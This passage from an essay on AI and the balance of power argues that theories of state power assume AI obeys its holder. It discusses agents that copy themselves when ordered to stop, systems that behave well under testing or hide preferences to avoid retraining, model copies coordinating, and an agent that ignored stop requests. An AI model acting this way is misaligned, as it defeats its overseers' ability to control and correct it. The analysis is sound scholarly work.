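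Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, shows how close the race between Chinese and American AI can look. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests published by Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had an incentive to publish tests its model does well on, but Kimi K3 still lost to Claude Fable 5, the strongest American model, on about two-thirds of them.

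For AI models, at least, a lag of less than a year contradicts the long monopoly that leading-sector theory needs. The evidence is less clear about whether a lead can reinforce itself, as in Sytsma's model. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was shortest in January 2025, so it has not been closing steadily. The gap in quality can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If models improve by 2 points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points, but if progress speeds up to 4 points a month, the gap is 16. The idea of a self-reinforcing lead is thus untested, and comparisons of released models could miss its early stages because American companies have not released some of their strongest models.

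### Falling prices and unequal computing power

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today will cost less than $8 in a year. Few technologies have become affordable to poor states and small armed forces so quickly. The levelling prediction is well supported for any fixed level of ability.

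Cheaper AI does much less to close the gap between states in how much AI they can run. American firms have about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. If the cost of running an agent falls 13-fold for everybody, both countries can run 13 times as many agents, and the ratio is still seven to one. A state that needs AI for a fixed task, such as translating intercepted messages, will soon have enough. The rich state keeps its advantage in research and in coordinating thousands of drones, where more computing power nearly always helps.

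The evidence on gaps therefore depends on the measure. Access to good models is becoming more equal, as Drezner expected and as Horowitz described in his scenario of rapid spread. Computing power is concentrated, which looks more like Horowitz's scenario of slow spread and is the closest match to the monopoly in leading-sector theory. It is untested whether that concentration will last long enough to change the ranking of states.

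### Inventing AI and using it

According to Microsoft, the United States leads the world in AI infrastructure and frontier models but ranked 24th in AI use at the end of 2025. On its face, this illustrates Ding's distinction between innovation and diffusion.

The ranking is also a problem for Ding's theory. The United States does very well on his count of universities able to train AI engineers, and it has an unusually large software industry. If skill infrastructure decided how widely people use AI, the United States should rank well above 21st. Ding could fairly reply that people don't need engineers to ask a chatbot everyday questions, and that his theory concerns firms that adapt AI to their own work. But then the best country-level data measure something his theory isn't meant to explain.

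The figures also don't show which countries profit. When a bank in the United Arab Emirates pays for an American model, the bank becomes more productive and the American company earns revenue. Leading-sector theory predicts that invention decides who gains, so it stresses the revenue, while diffusion theory predicts that use does and stresses the bank's productivity. Both countries can gain at once, so deciding between the theories would require comparing the two gains across whole economies. Nobody has yet done this, and both predictions remain untested.

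### Armed forces

The United States publishes the most about its military's use of AI. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the number of AI users at the Pentagon had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026).

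Use per person is much less impressive. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave totals of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but this seems unlikely, because 1.3 million people sending just one prompt a day would reach 57 million prompts in about six weeks. An earlier Fortune report said it was still unclear whether the work people produced with these tools was any good.

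Announcements can precede use by months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and service members got access at the end of August, more than six months later. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon signed contracts in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for frontier AI projects, worth up to $200 million each. These ceilings do not show how much the Pentagon has spent or which projects units now rely on.

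| | In use | Announced, or of unknown use | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GenAI.mil, with 1.7 million users; AI to rank targets and plan strikes in the 2026 war on Iran | Contracts worth up to $800 million in total; 100,000 agents that staff had built by April 2026 | All the services prefer one shared platform, but their fighting units look much as before |
| Ukraine | Drones in very large numbers, some of which can steer themselves to a target when jamming cuts the pilot's link | Greater autonomy for drones | A separate branch for uncrewed systems since 2024 |
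| China | No public count of users | Uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels shown at a Beijing parade in September 2025; an official aim of "intelligentised" warfare | A new force for military information networks since 2024 |

The figure of 100,000 agents comes from another DefenseScoop report and shows that many American staff are willing to experiment. The number of agents still in use would be more informative. Evidence on China comes mostly from parades, official writing and purchasing notices, which show what its forces want or have bought but very little about daily use.

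Adoption-capacity theory predicts that an armed force will quickly take up a technology that is cheap to use and fits its routines. The American figures support this prediction, as GenAI.mil gained more than a million users in under six months. Unlike radio in the early US Navy, a tool that drafts memos and summarises documents does not threaten anyone's authority.

Ukraine's experience gives some support to the prediction that cheap but disruptive innovations favour forces with fewer settled habits. Ukraine gave drones their own branch of the armed forces, which most larger militaries have not done. But urgency shaped its adoption of drones as much as organisation did. The theory's prediction about expensive and disruptive innovations is untested, because no armed force is known to have reorganised around AI that can direct a whole battle.

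Most American military use of AI so far is in the supporting roles that Ding and Dafoe expected, although in Ukraine AI is also used in weapons. Their estimate of the 2050s is untested and will remain so for years. Their more important claim, that states with a strong civilian AI industry will gain most, is also untested, because testing it requires comparing American and Chinese forces, and only the American side is public.

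### Why adoption figures cannot show a change in power

Microsoft ranks the United Arab Emirates first in the world for AI use, but the country has not become the world's leading power, partly because it is small. With roughly 11 million people, it could double its productivity and still produce far less than the United States.

The number of users also does not show how much each of them gains. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers in one country use AI and become 1 per cent more productive, while only 20 per cent of workers in another use it but become 10 per cent more productive. Output rises by 0.6 per cent in the first country and by 2 per cent in the second, although the first has three times the adoption rate. Surveys now measure adoption fairly well but hardly measure these productivity gains at all. User counts cover only deployment, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting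 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from both an AI system's capability and the change in society that follows deployment.

Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. Both Microsoft and Anthropic find that rich countries use AI more, so a high adoption rate may result from national strength rather than contribute to it. To show that AI had changed the balance of power, researchers would need to know how fast each country would have grown without it. They could get a partial answer by comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, in both the United States and China, but they would need Chinese data as good as the American data. AI's effect on armed forces is even harder to isolate because exercises are secret and wars are rare.

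The gains that executives expect from AI are small compared with the growth differences that shift power between states. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over three years AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent and productivity by 1.4 per cent, while slightly reducing employment. If only American firms made these gains, and a challenger's economy was growing two percentage points a year faster than the American one, the extra 0.8 per cent of output would delay the challenger's catching up by about five months. If the displaced workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere and the national gain reached 1.4 per cent, the delay would be about eight months. The survey also included British, German and Australian executives, and if Chinese firms gain as much as American ones, AI will not delay China's catching up.

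## Why these theories leave no room for AI acting against its holder

In all these theories, a state can fail to benefit from AI. Its armed forces may refuse to reorganise, its firms may lack engineers, or its rivals may copy its models within months. But the AI never works against the state, armed force or firm that holds it. The theories all make what can be called the tool assumption, that AI does what its holder intends, so more AI means more power for the holder.

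### Where the assumption sits

In the formula c × T, a state's gain is the amount of technology it has, T, multiplied by its ability to convert that technology, c. A fuller version would be c × T × s, where s is how far the AI's work serves its holder's ends. If s is 1, all of the work serves those ends. If s is 0.5, the holder gets half the benefit it expected, and if s is below zero, the AI does the holder more harm than good. The tool assumption sets s at 1 for every state and every system, so s drops out of the formula.

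| Theory | What AI adds | Who makes the choices | Why a holder may gain little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-capacity | New ways of fighting | Armed forces and armed groups | Too little money, or resistance to reorganising |
| Leading-sector | Early profits and growth | Governments and leading firms | Rivals copy the technology |
| Diffusion | Productivity across the economy | Firms and governments | Too few engineers |
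| General-purpose military transformation | Many military uses and a stronger industry | Armed forces and civilian firms | Weak civilian industry |
| Power transition | Labour, output per head or political capacity | Governments of the leading states | A rival grows faster |

These theories allow for disobedience by people but not by machines. Battleship admirals resisted the carrier, and naval officers resisted radio. Power transition theory has a variable, political capacity, for how well a government can draw on its people's resources. It has no similar variable for how well the government can direct AI, even in the earlier example where AI made up three-quarters of a state's workforce.

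In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so they have good reason to hand some military decisions to algorithms. This reasoning works only if algorithms are more obedient than soldiers. Horowitz doesn't argue for that assumption, though it is plausible for software that recognises images.

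Four things might explain why these theories leave out AI acting against its holder: their focus on states, the history they draw on, their self-imposed limits, and the practice of measuring power relative to rivals. Some of these explain the omission much better than others.

### The focus on states

Theories of international relations usually treat states as the main actors, which leaves no obvious place for an AI system that no state directs. But scholars include other actors when they need them. Horowitz tested his theory on terrorist groups, and Vernon's product cycle is about firms. Scholars can also keep the state as the unit of analysis and account for what goes wrong inside it, as they do with political capacity. The focus on states explains why these theories don't treat AI as an actor, but not why they leave out its disobedience even as a drawback.

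*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes to the other extreme. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper offers this as a way to diagnose problems where AI systems "behave like strategic counterparts", and makes no claim about what AI is. A theory of state power could make a smaller change by letting s vary. Treating AI as an actor becomes more useful if a system changes its behaviour in response to its holder's attempts to control it.

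In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner complained that Ding's book has "no choice variables". His complaint was about politics, but a theory that leaves governments so little room for choice is unlikely to allow for choices by machines.

### Machines without aims

A better explanation is that these theories draw on historical cases such as steam engines, electric motors and aircraft carriers, which had no goals of their own. A boiler could explode and kill the crew, but it could not choose when to explode or hide a crack from an inspector.

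If s was 1 in every historical case, the formulas c × T and c × T × s fit the past equally well, so the historical record cannot test the tool assumption. Even if a theory explains the rise of the United States or Russia's failure to electrify its army very well, that success is not evidence that the assumption will hold for AI.

Suicide bombing is a partial exception, because the weapon is a person who can change their mind. Horowitz treats this as a recruitment problem. That is probably adequate for a group that loses one attack when a bomber backs out, but it would be less adequate for an AI system that ran hundreds of operations at once.

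### The limits the authors set

Horowitz deliberately left the problem out. His 2018 article describes a range of systems, from narrow AI such as AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go, to a superintelligence that could solve many kinds of problems better than people. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence might take over the world and eliminate humanity as an unintended result of its programming. But he limits his analysis to narrow AI and calls AGI "beyond the scope of this paper".

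His reasons were sensible at the time. He thought narrow systems were most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and experts disagreed about whether AGI was fairly near or centuries away. In surveys he cites, only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

Horowitz also sets aside some problems with narrow AI. When he discusses image recognition, he leaves out "accidents, hacking, and other ways that systems could go awry". He notes that his warning about Chinese battle-management software assumes that "these algorithms operate as they are designed to operate", which is close to an explicit statement of the tool assumption.

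In a paragraph on when the lessons of electricity apply to AI, Ding and Dafoe say that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from electricity, but they don't work out what it would change. They also warn there that military competition may have changed since the nineteenth century. Ding told the ECIPE podcast that his book covers only technology's part in Britain's rise.

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists five security problems that AGI might cause, taken from a paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. One is the emergence of artificial entities "with their own agency" that threaten global security. Fearon leaves this one out, writing that he has no considered views on it. The introduction to the volume, which Horowitz co-edited, has a section headed "The Problem of Control", but that section is about deterring attacks and encouraging restraint between states.

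These limits are real, but the assumption that AI is a tool sometimes extends to systems outside them. Horowitz briefly considers AGI after excluding it, and says it would matter as a distinct point in the competition only if being first brought a clear reward. He therefore still thinks of AGI as a prize that one state might win before another.

AI has also moved beyond the narrow systems the article covers. Horowitz described those systems as having "no prospect of doing anything beyond that task", which isn't true of today's AI agents or the models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. The article limited its claims to narrow systems, so this isn't a flaw in the article, but it is a problem for anyone who applies its conclusions to the newer ones.

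### Losses that relative measures hide

Measures of relative capability do not change if two states lose the same proportion of their capability to AI systems they no longer control. States with capabilities of 100 and 80 hold 55.6 and 44.4 per cent of their combined total. If each loses 30 per cent, they are left with 70 and 56, and their shares stay the same. The challenger also still has 80 per cent of the leader's strength, the usual threshold for parity in power transition theory.

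| | Leader | Challenger | Uncontrolled AI | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 0 | 55.6%, 44.4% |
| Both lose 30 per cent, AI not counted | 70 | 56 | – | 55.6%, 44.4% |
| Both lose 30 per cent, AI counted | 70 | 56 | 54 | 38.9%, 31.1%, 30.0% |
| Only the leader loses 30 per cent, AI not counted | 70 | 80 | – | 46.7%, 53.3% |

Ignoring a shared loss is reasonable if the other state is the only danger. If two armies each lose a third of their shells, neither has gained an advantage over the other. But in the example, systems that neither state controls now hold the 54 lost units of capability. That is nearly as much as the challenger has, and both states have less capability left to deal with those systems.

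Some measures would not show even a single state's loss of control over its AI. CINC counts the energy a country consumes, and a data centre consumes energy whether or not its owner controls the AI running there. A count of computing power would also stay the same. GDP would reflect the loss if output fell, but not if the systems kept producing goods and services after their owners could no longer stop them.

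Relative measurement therefore explains why scholars might overlook a loss that rivals share equally, but not why they would overlook an unequal one. If only the leader loses control of 30 per cent of its capability, the challenger overtakes it, which is the kind of change these theories try to explain. Even a scholar who cares only about relative power has a reason to ask whether one state is more likely than another to lose control of its AI.

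### Three ways AI can fail its holder

The tool assumption can fail in three ways, and the theories can handle some better than others. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020), which predates the electricity article, distinguishes misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically, from accidents, in which AI causes harm nobody intended. A theory of state power also needs to separate accidents in which a system makes mistakes from those in which it pursues ends its holder doesn't want.

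| Failure | Example | Can the theories include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Targeting software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher | Yes, as a cost of adoption |
| Misuse by people | An officer turns a fleet of drones on the government | In part |
| Goal-directed action against the holder | An agent ordered to stop copies itself to another computer and carries on | No |

**Unreliability** fits easily into adoption-capacity theory. Suppose a program saves an intelligence unit 40 hours of work a day, but checking its output takes 15 hours and correcting its mistakes takes another five. The unit gains 20 hours instead of 40, so c is half as large as it seemed. An army that is good at testing software will gain more, just as an army that is good at training will. Horowitz expects commanders to trust a system more if they can predict and understand it, and operators to use it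 only if it is at least as effective or reliable as the alternatives.

**Misuse** fits these theories in some cases but not others. If foreign spies steal a model or take over a weapon, that can be treated as a transfer of capability from one state to another. Adoption-capacity theory also covers armed groups, so it can include terrorists who use AI. Misuse by someone inside the state is harder to explain. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on coups in which a political leader, an officer or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. After such a coup, the country could have the same GDP, army and computing power as before, so a measure of the state's capability alone would not show that the government had lost control of the state.

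An AI system takes **goal-directed action against the holder** when it pursues an end its holder doesn't want and chooses its actions accordingly, including actions that make it harder to stop. The system need not be conscious or hostile. If the holder cannot readily stop it, the holder has lost control. How likely this is remains disputed, but the theories can be applied to it either way.

These theories could not treat AI acting against its holder as ordinary unreliability, because copies of one model may all turn on the holder at once. If 1,000 drones each have a 5 per cent chance of failing on any day, independently of the others, the holder can expect about 950 to work and can buy a few more to make up the difference. If the drones instead run copies of one AI model, with a 5 per cent chance each day that they all turn on the holder together, the average number lost is still 50 a day.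 But the holder loses no drones on most days and faces 1,000 hostile ones on the rest.

A shared software fault could also disable all the drones at once, but it would not aim them at anyone or wait for a good moment. A system with its own goals might behave well while its holder was testing it, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of reliability than it is for an engine.

More capable AI might also be better at getting around its holder's controls, in which case s would fall as T rises. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 and s is 1 − T/10. A state with 5 units of AI gains 2.5 (5 × 0.5) and a state with 8 units gains only 1.6, while the state with the most AI, 12 units, loses 2.4.

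The theories could count this as a loss by adding s to the formula, but they don't explain what determines s. They explain c by money, engineers and willingness to reorganise. Engineers might raise s, because they can test systems and build safeguards, but willingness to reorganise might lower it, because the holder would give the AI more authority and find it harder to do without. If so, the armed force that adoption-capacity theory expects to gain most could be the most exposed to AI acting against it. These theories of technology and power don't draw on other security theories that deal with disobedient soldiers and allies.

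### A near approach: *National Power After AI*

Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, come closer to the problem. They criticise the idea that AI is a race in which each side's aircraft and businesses become, say, 10 per cent faster and the side that uses the most AI soonest wins. They say this idea leaves out the accidents and new vulnerabilities that come with AI, and the possibility that AI will change what power consists of.

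In these theories, a major innovation is like a change in the natural environment, which helps some species and harms others. An innovation can create new sources of power, as railways did for countries with access to steel. It can also change the value of old ones, and the theories predict that AI will make a large population less important and good scientists more important. Finally, it can change what states try to do. Before industrialisation, conquering territory was one of the main ways for a state to become richer, but afterwards it could do so by raising productivity.

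Unlike most of the theories, the report treats managing AI safely as a source of power. It quotes the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who compares large AI systems to bridges built before civil engineering was a rigorous discipline. It also describes attacks in which an enemy corrupts the data an AI system learns from, or shows the system images designed to confuse it. States whose organisations learn to handle these problems early should gain an advantage.

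Daniels and Chang expect people to use AI despite serious flaws because it is so valuable, whereas Horowitz expected operators to insist on reliability. If Daniels and Chang are right, a state may adopt AI quickly and discover the drawbacks later, so early adoption would be a poor measure of how much the state gains.

The report's closest example of AI departing from its holders' intentions is the "flash crash" of May 2010. The main American share index fell by about 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, apparently because automated trading programs reacted to a large sale and then to one another. Daniels and Chang worry about similar reactions between automated systems that run city services. The crash harmed people who had not instructed their programs to cause it, but it was a failure of reliability in a group of programs, none of which was pursuing a goal of its own.

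Their discussion of authoritarian rule relies more heavily on the tool assumption. They cite research that found that more than 1.5 per cent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police or informed for it. AI could do much of this work more cheaply, which might tempt other governments towards authoritarian rule. A government would also depend on fewer officials who might refuse orders or change sides. But relying on AI instead would make the government more secure only if the AI was more loyal than the officials it replaced.

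The appendix to Daniels and Chang's report defines autonomy as some delegation of decision-making to another entity, human or machine. Autonomy doesn't require intelligence, as a landmine shows, and an intelligent information system can advise a pilot without having any autonomy. Anyone who delegates a decision has to consider whether the delegate will make it as intended, so the definition raises the question of control, which Daniels and Chang don't pursue. They suggest that defence planners may one day count autonomous systems as they once counted soldiers, though planners also had to allow for soldiers deserting. They write that AI may change what states want, but do not consider that an AI system might have aims of its own.

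### The same premise in 2026

The assumption persists even as AI becomes more capable. Clancy and Naugle define today's agents as autonomous systems "capable of pursuing complex goals", yet they also assume that these agents become an "instrument of national power", as their comparison with air power implies.

In the paper, control means independence from other countries. The paper measures AI sovereignty partly by the share of a nation's computing power that comes from domestic sources. A country with 80 domestic units and 20 foreign ones would score 0.8 on this measure, even if every agent running on the domestic units stopped obeying.

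The paper's supplement measures AI training by computation, dataset size and time. It leaves out alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match those of its developers, because the measure is only rough. The paper also calls some uses "feared", such as AI that directs a whole national economy, because a country may not have the resources to achieve them.

Clancy and Naugle take threats to AI seriously. They describe Iran's drone attacks on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and they leave corrupted training data and AI security for later work. They also accept that their main assumptions are open to debate. Assuming that AI won't act against its holder does little harm when they estimate how much electricity and water a national AI programme needs, but it matters more when they treat the resulting total as a measure of power.

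*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes AI's most significant effects as the ways it "enhances or threatens" the main functions of statecraft. It groups these effects under deterrence and military force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its surroundings. This framing covers harm as well as benefit, but it still starts with AI's effects on state functions.

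The omission is no longer universal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists "large-scale misalignment or loss of control" as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. None of its nine main recommendations is directly about keeping American systems under control, though talks with China could cover the subject. One advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. A state that did so would be relying on a system it had not built and might not know how to control.

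### When a narrow theory is enough

A theory of relative power doesn't have to explain everything that AI might do, and one that tried to cover engineers, alliances and disobedient AI might explain none of them well. Whether Ding is right about why the United States overtook Britain doesn't depend on whether future AI obeys its holders.

Dafoe's own work is good evidence for this defence. In 2020 he wrote that superintelligent AI could threaten human control and existence more than any other risk, so he knew of this risk when his later article on electricity left it out. He describes several ways of thinking about AI, including as a superintelligence and as a general-purpose technology, and says that they are "not mutually exclusive". Even someone who worries mainly about superintelligence needs to understand the economic and political conditions in which people would build it. The theories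 of state power help because they explain which governments and companies will have the means to build advanced AI and why they will feel pressure to hurry.

Much of the theories' practical advice also holds without the assumption that AI is a tool. A country that trains more AI engineers will be better at spreading AI and probably at noticing when it goes wrong. An army that uses AI to sort drone video can rely on Horowitz's analysis, because that is the kind of system he wrote about.

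The defence fails when somebody uses the theory to make decisions about systems outside its scope. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The commission may not have taken the idea from any of these scholars. But the usual argument for such a programme is that the first state to get the technology will gain power over its rival, and their theories have the same form. Horowitz excluded AGI from his analysis, and no historical case shows that a state can rely on AGI to do what the state intends.

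Acting on the theory can also make its premise less likely to hold. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Suppose a country is four months ahead and needs three months to test its newest model thoroughly. A government that considers only c × T will see testing as losing three-quarters of its lead and will be inclined to skip it, although testing is how it would find out whether s is close to 1.

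## Security theories in which an instrument fails its owner

The theories of technology and power assume that an instrument serves its owner, but other parts of security studies do not. Scholars of civil-military relations ask why armies obey governments that could not stop them by force. Others study how nuclear weapons might go off by accident, or how competition pushes states to adopt technologies they would rather avoid. A few writers have applied these ideas to AI, with mixed success.

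### Governments and their armed servants

A country needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever its government asks and obedient enough to do only that. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) made this the basic problem of civil-military relations. Feaver's 2003 book *Armed Servants* treats it as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives work to another (the agent) who has different preferences and is hard to observe.

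Civilians decide how closely to monitor the armed forces. Officers decide whether to "work", which means doing what the civilians want, or to "shirk", which means following their own preferences. Shirking is usually much milder than a coup. Officers might drag their feet, leak documents or exaggerate the cost of an operation they dislike. Feaver argues that they obey when they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. In simplified form, an officer shirks if:

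gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose an officer gains 10 from shirking and loses 100 if punished, and civilians detect half of all shirking. If they punish a third of what they detect, the officer's expected loss from punishment is about 17, so the officer obeys. If they punish only a sixth, it is about 8, so the officer shirks. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive civilians are likely to be.

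*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two clear cases of shirking. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. In late 1992 and early 1993 Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, thwarted Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his post. Everyone could see what both generals were doing, so better monitoring would not have helped Clinton.

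Monitoring an AI agent is in some ways easier than monitoring a general. Its owner can record every action it takes and test it in thousands of staged situations, which no government can do with a general. But *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that the principal has to understand what an agent is doing as well as observe it, and that a deceptive agent makes this harder.

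In March 2026 CNAS warned that as people hand over more military tasks to AI, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it. It gave the example of a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. People also question a system less once it has performed quickly and consistently, according to INSS's *Losing the Loop*. An AI system that concealed its aims would therefore face the least scrutiny after a long period of good behaviour, when its owner would probably also have given it the most authority.

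### Whether punishment means anything to an AI system

Officers fear losing their rank, income or freedom. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that similar threats would work on AI agents, which do not necessarily care about money. Developers could train them to care about their own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that punishment is supposed to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they are incompetent rather than disloyal, and penalties do not fix incompetence.

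In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic. An AI agent needs computing power, energy and money for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should deter it whether or not it is conscious. The main obstacle is working out which agent to punish. In their opening example, a home assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults other companies' models, and the household ends up with illegal access to a defence contractor's network. Deleting one copy achieves little if the others keep pursuing the same goal.

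One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. Courts could seize its property, so the AI systems would have reason to share control only with others with the same goals. Over time, badly run corporations would lose their money and computing power, and each surviving corporation would behave like a single agent with assets at risk.

Controlling AI systems by giving them property they could lose is more plausible in commerce than in war. A trading agent can't stop a court from freezing its account, but a system that commands drones might be able to resist. The property would also give AI systems resources they could use. Feaver's theory of civil-military relations has a similar limit, because it works best where a coup is almost unthinkable and the government can be sure of carrying out its punishments.

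The holder of an AI system can also retrain it until its preferences change, which no president can do to a general. Armed forces do try to instil values, and *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the individual services to agency theory. But training can teach an AI system the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy may decide that the bedroom is allowed. A system that expected retraining would also have a reason to hide its preferences.

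Kolt, like Arbel and colleagues, draws on economics and law and writes mostly about commercial agents. Nobody seems to have applied Feaver's theory in detail to AI systems under military command.

### When control weakens an army

Governments that fear their own officers often make their armies worse at fighting. Talmadge (2015) argues in *The Dictator's Army* that a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts large exercises, keeps decisions at the top and discourages units from talking to one another. Each of these practices makes it harder to organise a coup, but also harder to organise an attack on the enemy.

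Talmadge's cases are North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran. Iraq is especially useful because its practices changed during a single war. Saddam Hussein controlled his army tightly early in the war with Iran, and it performed poorly despite its better equipment. After serious defeats in 1986, he let some units train harder and gave their commanders more freedom. In April 1988, Iraqi forces recaptured the al-Faw peninsula in less than two days. The reforms can't explain all of the improvement, because Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq was using chemical weapons.

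Controls can also create new dangers. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017), a study of authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, finds that heavy protection against coups was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not when it was low. The political scientist Jonathan Powell argues that this is because threatened leaders hesitate to send their best protective units to fight rebels.

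The trade-off between power and control applies fairly directly to AI. A holder that distrusts its AI can limit its access to weapons, require human approval for each strike, or keep information from it. These measures lower c, the holder's ability to convert AI into power, to raise s, the extent to which the AI serves its holder. If they cut c from 1 to 0.8 and raise s from 0.6 to 0.95, the gain from each unit of AI rises from 0.6 to 0.76. But if s was already 0.95, the same cut in c reduces the gain from 0.95 to 0.76. A holder therefore needs to know how trustworthy its AI is to tell whether controls would increase its gain.

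Rulers also divide their forces so that one can watch another. Saddam Hussein, for instance, kept the Republican Guard separate from the regular army. This works when the forces have different commanders and interests, but copies of one AI model may share both. They might even coordinate without communicating, since each copy could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. Buying models from several companies should help, though less than it appears to if some companies train their models on the others' outputs.

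No study seems to apply Talmadge's findings to armed forces that distrust their own AI. The research on AI and coups that Fearon cites is about people who use loyal AI to seize power, which is a different problem.

### Accidents that nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

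His main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and each decision made sense given what the operators could see.

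Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested it against a more optimistic school, whose researchers had studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and found that constant training, a strong safety culture and duplicate safeguards could make dangerous work very reliable. The nuclear forces should have been a good case for the optimists, because they had all three and no accidental war had occurred, but Sagan found a long series of near misses.

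During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

Safeguards can cause accidents. In 1968 an American bomber was circling the radar station at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. The bomber crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, American commanders might have lost contact with the bomber and the station at the same time and concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

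Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. The carriers' good record also shows that organisation matters. Still, Sagan's evidence strongly supports the narrower point that a holder can come close to disaster even when the weapon has no aims of its own and the crew wants to obey.

Scharre applied this theory to autonomous weapons in a 2016 report, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended it to AI more broadly in 2018. The theory fits AI well because AI agents call on other agents, their developers update them often, and they act faster than people can follow. The flash crash of 2010 had the same combination of complexity and speed.

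Redundancy offers less protection when the safeguards are copies of one model. Suppose three systems check each target, and each misses 1 per cent of mistakes. If their failures are independent, only one mistake in a million will get past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the systems are identical copies given the same data, they will miss the same mistakes, so one in a hundred will get past all three.

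Punishment can make accidents more likely. It does little to deter them, because nobody intends an accident, and it can lead people to hide their mistakes. Sagan found that military units hid mistakes to avoid blame, which kept their superiors from learning from them. An officer who expects trouble for reporting an AI system's strange behaviour may also keep quiet.

Accident theory does not include an adversary. Once the Air Force had repaired the wiring at Volk Field, the bear that triggered the false alarm was not going to look for another weakness, but an AI system that pursued its own ends might.

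### Competition that takes away the choice

A state can also lose control of its own course while all its machines work perfectly. In 2015 Dafoe published an account of technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Some older writers had treated technology almost as a being with its own will. Later sociologists objected that detailed histories contain only people making decisions. Dafoe answers that people do choose, but military and economic competition determines which choices can last.

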